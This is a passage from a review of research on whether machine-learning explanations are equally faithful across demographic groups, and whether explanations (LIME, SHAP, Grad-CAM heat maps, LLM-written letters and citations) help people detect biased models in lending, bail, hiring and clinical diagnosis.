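A fidelity gap can hide discrimination. Suppose the lender approved 95% of group A and 70% of group B. A simple model that approves everybody would then have the same fidelities as in the example, while capturing nothing about how the lender decides. Anyone who used it to check for discrimination would see equal approval rates and miss the 25-point difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, for two groups, the explanation misstates the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between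 the groups' average errors. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out in that average, so if the 30 errors in group B were 15 of each, the simple model would get the group's approval rate right.

### Large gaps in two datasets, small ones in two others

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network and a much simpler model, logistic regression, on each of four datasets, leaving out the protected characteristic. They then explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two simple models that imitate the whole original: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The table gives some of the gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points.

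| Outcome predicted | Records | Groups | LIME: worst group below average | LIME: difference between groups | Decision tree: difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Men and women | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
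| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The gaps in the medical and criminal justice data were therefore only about 2 points. LIME's gaps were also small for all four logistic regressions, at most 2.4 points, probably because LIME uses a linear approximation, which suits a linear model.

The group with the least accurate explanations was often not a minority. In seven of 16 combinations of dataset, model and whole-model explanation, it was the largest group. LIME's results on the income data show a similar pattern. When there are only two groups, you can divide how far the worse-served group falls below the average by the gap between the groups to get the better-served group's share of the people. That share is about a third here, so the explanations were less accurate for the majority, who were men.

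SHAP showed no gap between groups when it used every input, but this reflects how the researchers measured accuracy. SHAP attributions always add up to the model's exact output, so they reproduce every decision whether or not they credit the right inputs. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the inputs, as a refusal letter does.

### What causes the gaps, and what reduces them?

A shortage of data about one group can't be the main cause of LIME's gap in the income data. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained the neural network on equal numbers of men and women, the gap fell only from 20.6 to 19.1 points.

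They also suggest that less fair models have larger fidelity gaps, but their own results for reoffending count against this. The network predicted reoffending at rates that differed by 22 points between the racial groups, a larger difference than the income model had between men and women, yet the fidelity gaps were tiny. When the researchers retrained the law school network to treat racial groups more alike, the decision tree's gap did fall from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But they had also stopped balancing the numbers of students who passed and failed, and that change alone reduced the gap to 3.9 points.

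Another possible cause is that the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to. In the intensive-care data, the researchers kept only ten inputs that revealed little about a patient's sex, and the gap fell to 0.6 points or less. However, the new model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a simple model could match most of its predictions by always predicting survival.

Attempts to reduce these gaps had mixed results. Retraining LIME's stand-in model with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Even on the income data, where the improvement was clearest, gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Giving the decision tree equal numbers of cases from each group mostly didn't help, and it widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data.

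### Stability, and later attempts to find gaps

Explanations can differ between groups in ways other than fidelity. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) also tested stability (whether similar people get similar explanations), consistency (whether repeated runs agree) and sparsity (how few inputs an explanation uses). They compared men and women in the German loan data and in student records, and racial groups in the COMPAS data.

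Of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, 30 showed a statistically significant gap between groups. Chance alone could produce about eight. Gaps appeared in 13 of 54 tests of fidelity, 11 of 36 tests of sparsity, 5 of 36 tests of stability and 1 of 36 tests of consistency. Dai and colleagues point out that a difference in sparsity isn't necessarily unfair, because the model may really use more information about one group.

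They measured fidelity differently from Balagopalan and colleagues. They added a little noise to every input outside the explanation's top five and recorded how much the prediction changed. A large change meant that the explanation had missed an important input. SHAP, which had no fidelity gap between groups under the other measure, had gaps more often than any other method under this one. Whether a method appears equally faithful for different groups therefore depends on the measure, as does whether it appears faithful at all.

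In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found gaps far more often when they explained language models that classify text. The quality of explanations differed significantly between men and women in 72.4% of 5,040 tests, and in 54.8% the difference also reached the usual threshold for a small effect. The models were small by current standards, and the task in two of the four datasets was to identify gender, so gender mattered more than usual. The COMPAS records are a fairer test because sex is only one item in them. On those records, two standard measures of faithfulness showed gaps in 63% of runs, while versions that partly mask words instead of deleting them showed gaps in fewer than 40%.

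Biased training data can't be the only cause of these gaps. Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that differed only in their gendered words, and more than 80% of runs still showed gaps. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute, along with the data and the model. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) had already investigated causes in the data, such as small samples and missing variables.

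Other recent studies found little difference between groups. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) scored the stability of explanations from 0 to 1 and compared groups in the German loan data and two sets of student records. The gaps ranged from 0.002 to 0.07, and the largest in each dataset came from a neural network. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) examined models that screen for diabetic eye disease. Predictions were more accurate for some ethnic groups than others, but the heat maps were fairly similar across groups, and differences between the maps were not significantly linked to the differences in accuracy. Similar maps could still be wrong, so their similarity isn't direct evidence that they are equally faithful.

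In medical imaging, a raw gap in explanation accuracy between groups can also be misleading. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) notes that small lesions are harder to locate, so a group with smaller lesions will get worse scores even from an unbiased method. A map of where lesions typically occur, made without looking at the patient's image, can outscore maps from trained models. A fair comparison therefore has to adjust for differences between cases and for the score that is possible without looking at the image.

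### When a language model writes the explanation

In the study that produced the German refusal letters, Van den Bulck and colleagues also had five models write to Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law school applicants about hypothetical decisions against them. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience is usually considered better. Since 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had one to five years of experience, the letters were right about whether the most important factor counted for or against the employee for 37% of women and 70% of men.

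The researchers then relabelled younger employees as older and changed nothing else. The accuracy of the letters barely changed (34% before, 32% after). GPT-4o mini was making the same mistake about anyone with little experience, regardless of their stated age, and more of those people were young. Hiding protected characteristics from a language model can't remove a gap of this kind.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, did react to race. When it could see the law school applicants' race, its letters told 38% of non-white applicants that protected characteristics played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The letters had a 250-word limit, and those with this disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other circumstances. Every combination tested showed a significant gap between groups, except the two most expensive models when protected characteristics were hidden.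 With 100 applicants per dataset, the study could have missed small gaps.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) examined written justifications instead of attributions. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) received 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the name or another sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion. The scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. The study used eight measures of each justification: length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging, reading level, variety of vocabulary, technical terms and a "faithfulness proxy".

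All eight measures showed significant differences, with p-values below $10^{-62}$. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference between the two texts in each pair was typically above zero, which is true of almost any two texts that aren't identical. The study didn't compare two names from the same group, so it can't show how much a justification would change with any change of name, even within a group.

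Differences in a consistent direction are better evidence, but there were few of them. Justifications for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men, and gave more reasons. Muslim applicants got about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, but in only eight scenarios. No difference by race or age was significant. Qwen3 32B was the most erratic model. Its paired justifications differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama, and it sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

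The faithfulness proxy compares a model's justification of the stated decision with its justification of the opposite decision in the same scenario. The score is higher when the two texts differ more in meaning. It is hard to see how this measures faithfulness, since the model made neither decision and its justifications therefore have no decision process to describe.

Even for a model that made the decisions itself, the score could rate unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. A lending model that bases its decisions only on debt could faithfully cite the applicant's level of debt for both a refusal and an approval, and its explanations would score low because they were similar. A model that gave false, unrelated reasons each time would score high.

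Veldanda treats the proxy as exploratory and warns that it can't distinguish well-grounded explanations from uniformly generic ones. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally full explanations, cut the group differences on the proxy by 78 to 95%, but perhaps only by making every explanation equally vague. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging.

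### Does a fidelity gap change decisions?

No experiment appears to have shown that a fidelity gap changes real decisions. Dai and colleagues imagine doctors who misdiagnose more women because the explanations for women hide a model's faults, and they call for studies with people. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer, who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They assumed that the officer decides correctly this often:

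| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews using explanations from LIME. The researchers justify the figures for poor explanations only by calling them reasonable.

If the model is right 90% of the time, by these figures the officer would be right 90.0% of the time with good explanations and 87.8% with poor ones. A 15-point fidelity gap between two groups would then change the share of correct decisions by about a third of a percentage point. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that the effect could be over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

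Whether a poor explanation helps or harms decisions is itself an assumption. In the simulation, a poor explanation helps when the model is wrong, because it makes the officer suspicious. In the hypothetical example with doctors, a poor explanation misleads them because it looks convincing. The effect probably depends on whether people can tell that an explanation is poor, and an employee who reads that a short work history counted against them has little reason to doubt it.

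## Do explanations help people notice that a model discriminates?

Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't seem to be enough by itself to prevent discrimination, though many people hope that anyone who sees a model's reasons will notice the discriminatory ones and overrule them (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025). In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one programmed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people with a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI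 chose equally between groups.

An explanation can improve on this only if it shows the factor that makes the model discriminate. The person reading it has to recognise that factor as a protected characteristic or a proxy for one, and object to its use. They then have to overrule the model where it is wrong and accept its output where it is right.

### Rating predictions that depend on race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help people see that a model is unfair. They trained a simple model on the COMPAS records to predict reoffending, with race as one of its inputs. They trained a second version on data altered to reduce racial bias, which brought the model's weight on race close to zero.

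The participants were 160 US crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Each saw six defendants with the model's predictions and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Depending on their group, participants saw the weight of each input, statistics about the training data, the outcomes of similar cases, or a counterfactual explanation. The counterfactual explanation stated when a Black defendant would have received a better prediction if they were white.

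Participants rated the biased version as less fair than the altered one, and gave lower ratings to the predictions that depended on race. Counterfactual explanations exposed those predictions significantly better than lists of weights did. But counterfactual explanations lowered the ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who thought it fair or had no view didn't rate the biased version any lower. When the explanation described the whole model, people who already trusted machine learning became even more confident that the model was fair.

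Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed less without one. It also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. A third of the predictions each participant saw depended on race, but Dodge and colleagues found only 23 such predictions among roughly 1,000 defendants. A judge who received counterfactual explanations for all these defendants would see race mentioned about once in every 44 cases, although the model gave weight to race in every case.

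### An explanation that leaves out race

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly without mentioning the inputs that people would object to. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with a simple case. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the model uses only the second. An explanation that uses only the first will match the model for every person, but readers won't learn from it that the model uses the second.

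Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the effect of such omissions on law students, using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 students which inputs a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender. The inputs they most wanted were earlier spells in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students most wanted.

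The researchers showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
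| Explanation with the two wanted inputs, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also focused mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The accuracy of an explanation mattered less. The explanation in the second row included two inputs that the model ignored, yet it led students to the same verdict as the model itself did. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

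Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, so the experiment shows what a dishonest developer could do, but not how often this happens. It measured the students' trust in the model, but they did not decide any bail cases. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. This suggests being able to question a model may help, at least for someone who thinks to ask about race. Popoola and Sheppard say post hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs can't reliably certify that it is fair.

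### Gender and women's colleges

Even when an explanation shows the relevant input, people may not recognise it as a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a model that used gender with one that used the applicant's university. In the second model, women's colleges acted as a proxy for gender.

In the study, 350 US participants predicted whether applicants on the lending website Prosper would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented a gender or university for each applicant and made the models biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model recommended three of the five men and two of the five women, so women's approval rate was two-thirds of men's. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the model's prediction. The researchers didn't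 mention fairness until after the first round.

The table shows how the chart changed participants' answers in that round, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

| Effect of adding the chart | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women approved, percentage points | −13 | −7 |
| Men approved, percentage points | −4 (not significant) | 0 |
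| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

When the chart showed gender, people noticed the unfairness but still approved fewer women than people who saw no chart. When it showed the university, they didn't notice the unfairness, and they also approved fewer women than the no-chart group. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped participants rationalise the model's predictions. People who saw the chart tended to adopt the model's view of universities, while those who didn't see it relied on their own opinions. One participant without the chart had never heard of Kenyon College, and one with it wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

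The researchers' way of counting answers may exaggerate this effect. They treated "neutral" as agreement with the model, so a participant who saw that gender had counted against a woman and chose "neutral" was recorded as rejecting her. The chart also raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but this doesn't count in its favour, because the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the repayment outcomes too, so following the model's bias made people more accurate.

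Before the second round, participants learned that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning threshold. Some participants with the university model also learned which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had the chart, learning both facts raised women's approvals by 10 points and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates by 0.16. Without the chart, learning both facts made people see the model as unfair but didn't significantly change their decisions.

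The chart had made decisions less fair, and the disclosure mostly reversed that effect. People who had the chart and the full disclosure produced a ratio only 0.03 higher than people who had neither, and the difference was not significant. This doesn't show that explanations work if people also learn about the bias. Practice may also account for some of the change, because nobody did a second round without a disclosure. In every condition, people's decisions were still fairer than the model's own.

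A few participants deferred to the model even after learning that it was biased. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Explanations may also have a lasting influence. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions.

### Overruling the model in the right cases

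People who notice that a model is biased still have to work out which of its outputs are wrong because of that bias. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 laypeople, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It made six errors, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

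One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "wife". The highlights came from two separate models that gave the same recommendations. Both sets of highlights were faithful to their models, so any differences came from which words people saw.

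| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating of the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The group that saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair and overruled it more often. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a 4.5 percentage point difference in overrides. Across both groups with highlights, people who rated the AI least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overruled 31%. But the extra overrides reversed correct recommendations about as often as wrong ones.

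Highlighting gendered words did make errors more equal. Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this 19-point gap to just under 10 points. Highlighting job-related words widened it, because participants became less willing to overrule the AI when its answer fitted the stereotype.

A gap can shrink like this without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. Someone who followed every recommendation would be right 57% of the time, and would call three of the four female professors teachers but none of the male professors. Tossing a coin for each biography instead would, on average, remove the gap but lower accuracy to 50%. The participants who saw gendered words did better than a coin, but their overrides narrowed the gap in a similar way.

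Whether the result counts as fairer depends on the goal. It spreads the errors more evenly, which matters if a recruiter uses such predictions to decide who sees an advertisement for a professorship. But it does so partly by misclassifying more male professors as teachers. De-Arteaga told the business school that explanations don't lead people to "better quality decisions or fairer decisions".

Overruling a model because it uses gender can also be a mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which including a protected characteristic made women or Black people better off, and point out that leaving one out doesn't guarantee fair outcomes. The recipient of an explanation that mentions gender therefore can't tell from it whether the model is treating women worse.

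### Random bias displays in a parole experiment

An explanation could instead show directly how a model's errors differ between groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, designed a chart that shows a model's overall ethnic bias and how much each input contributes to it. To produce such a chart for a real model, they propose measuring how often its predictions of reoffending turn out to be right for each group, and taking the difference, $S$. A program would then shuffle one input among all the defendants and measure the difference again. The contribution of input $j$ is

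$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj},$$

where $S_{kj}$ is the difference after the $k$th of $K$ shuffles. If shuffling the number of earlier crimes makes the difference shrink, that input was contributing to the bias. A chart like this could expose a proxy that nobody had suspected.

In the experiment, 48 US participants without legal training, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole, using profiles based on the COMPAS records. The researchers used each criminal history for Black and white men and women alike, so that no group was more likely to have reoffended. Every participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and the bias chart, in varying orders.

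Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. Both gaps fell by more than half, and the researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. They call the improvement over plain advice marginal in the abstract but significant in the conclusion.

However, participants decided eight cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and these unequal numbers could produce the same pattern without any change in how people decide. Eight cases include only four Black and four white candidates, so a participant who gets three right in one group and two in the other has a gap of 25 percentage points. Chance gaps like this tend to shrink as the number of cases grows.

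The last column of the table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time in each group.

| Condition | Cases in each group | Accuracy | Gap by race, points | Gap by sex, points | Gap from chance alone, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 60.2% | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With AI advice | 8 | 59.4% | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With advice and bias chart | 16 | 59.8% | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

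The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not good evidence that participants were biased to begin with or that the chart helped. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the experiment showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of cases, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving participants the same number of cases in each condition would settle the question.

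Participants' parole refusals also seemed more accurate with the chart, since on average 63% of the people they refused had reoffended, compared with 45% when they decided alone. Half of all the candidates had reoffended, so if someone is right 60% of the time overall, more than half of the people they refuse must have reoffended. The 45% average is therefore more likely to come from participants who refused very few people, whose individual percentages can be extreme.

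The experiment also used no real AI. The researchers balanced the advice so that it was right half the time for every group, so it couldn't help predict who would reoffend. Someone who followed all of it would have refused equal shares of Black and white candidates, so the advice could have made decisions more equal. A random number generator produced the charts. Half showed high bias and half showed low bias, regardless of whether the advice was right.

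This design let the researchers study participants' own biases without adding those of a model, but it also meant that participants had no discriminatory model to detect or correct. If the charts had an effect, it must have been more general, perhaps making people think harder about fairness. The gap between men and women also fell, although the charts showed only ethnic bias, which would fit either a general effect or chance.

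Participants agreed with the advice 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant difference. The chart also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants correctly identified which group the chart showed as disadvantaged only 60% of the time.

### Perceived fairness and fair decisions

Explanations can make a system seem fairer without changing its outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues' two groups with highlights rated the fairness of the same recommendations a full point apart. The people affected by decisions may respond similarly. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario and found that explanations made them feel more fairly informed, which contributed to how fair they found the system overall. Being able to contest the decision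 made the process itself seem fairer. If a lender asks applicants whether they felt fairly treated, their answers may therefore depend more on its explanation letters than on its model.

People in these experiments felt reassured when an explanation listed only ordinary-looking inputs, whether the explanation was honest, as with the biographies, or deceptive, as with the bail model. They shifted decisions towards the disadvantaged group when they saw obvious signs of gender alongside a familiar stereotype, or when somebody told them which group was losing out. Even then, they had no reliable way to tell which outputs were wrong. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study saw applicants one at a time, so anyone who wanted to approve more women couldn't compare applicants and choose the strongest.

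Most of the participants were laypeople making decisions that affected no one. Professionals know more about their own cases, so a trial that gave clinicians biased diagnostic models is a useful further test. None of these experiments used explanations written by a language model.

A lender can look for unequal treatment by comparing its approval rates for men and women, without explaining any individual decision. Goyal and colleagues made this comparison to get the 65% figure they disclosed. But it requires a record of each applicant's gender, and the Prosper data had none, so the researchers had to invent it.

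## Do explanations protect patients when a clinician uses a biased model?

Hospital clinicians made many more wrong diagnoses when they used a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce these errors, according to a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023).

### Age presented as pneumonia

The trial was an online survey of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. It used nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one, so each vignette counted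 as three diagnoses.

The first two vignettes came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were alone. The next six included a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. In three of these, all the scores came from a standard, reasonably accurate model, and in the other three the score for one disease was biased. (The ninth vignette offered advice from a hypothetical colleague instead.)

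BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes three biases, and each clinician encountered one of them. One model gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to everyone with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

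The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well as scores. The explanation was a heat map over the X-ray, shown whenever a score was above 50. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map marked part of the lung that a doctor would want to check. The biased model's map marked features such as low bone density. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, this was because the researchers had trained that model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. The map for the heart failure bias highlighted body fat, Axios reported in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

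Alone, the clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right. The table shows how the models changed this.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the accuracy the clinicians lost by using the biased models. The results don't establish that heat maps help with a good model either, since the 1.5-point gain there could easily be due to chance.

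Jabbour had expected the maps to work. She told The Hospitalist that the team considered them obvious because they highlighted only areas of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. The trial can't show how many clinicians overlooked this and how many saw a highlighted rib but didn't know how to interpret it.

### Who would get the wrong diagnosis?

When the biased models gave no explanations, clinicians lost accuracy mostly by diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, which lowered their specificity (the share of people without a disease whom they correctly clear of it). If a hospital used these models, people over 80 would get false diagnoses of pneumonia and obese people would get false diagnoses of heart failure, while the real cause of their breathing trouble might go untreated. The filter bias could affect every patient at a hospital that processes its X-rays in a particular way, regardless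 of the patient's traits.

A bias against obese patients would probably also be a racial bias. At the large US hospital studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), records listed obesity as an active condition for 18% of Black patients and 7% of white patients. If obese patients in both groups were falsely diagnosed at the same rate, these errors would affect more than twice as large a share of Black patients as of white patients. This is an inference, because the trial's main results compare clinicians who had different kinds of help, not different groups of patients.

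The trial also tested errors in only one direction. Jenna Wiens, one of its senior authors, gives the example of training data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from such data to give women low scores. But the trial showed a heat map only for scores above 50, so under the same rule a woman whose heart failure the model missed would have no map, and her doctor would have only the low score to question.

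Results may well differ in practice. Clinicians may be more careful with a real patient than in an online survey, or more rushed. The participants were also young, with a median age of 34, and their role was to decide on treatment. A radiologist might learn more from a strange heat map.

### Where, but not what

The way these heat maps are calculated limits what any reader can learn from them. The trial used a method called Grad-CAM. An image model contains many detectors, each of which responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the strength of detector $k$'s response at position $(i,j)$ and let $y$ be the model's score for the disease. Grad-CAM first works out how much the score depends on each detector, averaged over all $Z$ positions, and then adds the detectors up at each position:

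$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The heat map $M$ shows where detectors responded but not which ones. A value of 3 at a point on the map may have come entirely from a detector of fluid or entirely from a detector of thin bone. The map also discards evidence against the disease, because it replaces every negative total with zero.

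The area a heat map highlights can still be a useful clue. Pneumonia is not in the bones, so a map that highlights bones should raise suspicion. Earlier studies cited in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found models that relied on chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, or a surgeon's pen marks on the skin. Researchers call such cues shortcuts because they predict the right answer in the training data without being part of the disease. A heat map has a reasonable chance of exposing a shortcut that is confined to one part of the image.

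Signs of a patient's race aren't confined to one part of a chest X-ray. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which human experts can't do. Their score was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of X-rays.

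The researchers then tried to find where in the image this information was. Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps, but no region stood out consistently. Covering the highlighted regions left the score above 0.86. The researchers also divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained new models with one square blanked out. Whichever square they removed, the models could still tell white patients from others with a score of at least 0.90. Patients' weight, their diagnoses and the brightness of their bones didn't explain the result.

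A model trained only to detect disease also picked up information about race. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced its final layer with one that predicts race, it scored 0.86 for Black patients. They warn that if such a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images couldn't tell. An explanation that highlights the lung wouldn't show that the model had used race either.

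But a model that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it in its diagnoses, as Sutariya and Petersen (2026) point out in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that differences in missed diagnoses between racial groups tended to disappear after they accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Sutariya and Petersen's own diagnostic models, trained with several precautions against bias, carried much less information about race, with a score of 0.64.

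The researchers also blacked out almost everything except the lungs. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the score barely changed, at 0.63. On another hospital's X-rays, it fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but the models also became worse at diagnosis. Because the lungs alone still reveal something about race, a heat map confined to them may give a clinician false reassurance.

Some evidence suggests that models use patients' demographic information. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that models for three chest conditions tended to have larger gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups if they were better at predicting patients' demographics. This is a correlation, so something else could have caused both.

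When a model's errors differ by race, the cause may be something that no heat map could show. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two US hospitals. No model was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for any racial group. But a hospital also needs a cut-off score above which the model reports a disease. With one cut-off for everyone, false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

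The scores differed in level between patient groups, so using the same cut-off for everyone led to unequal errors. A heat map shows which parts of one image raised one score, so even a faithful heat map could fail to reveal this problem. To detect it, the hospital would have to count false alarms separately for each group.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Language models can give doctors a different kind of explanation by citing passages from medical texts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

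Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and switched away from 23 right ones.

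What they did when CORA disagreed with them depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician right: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

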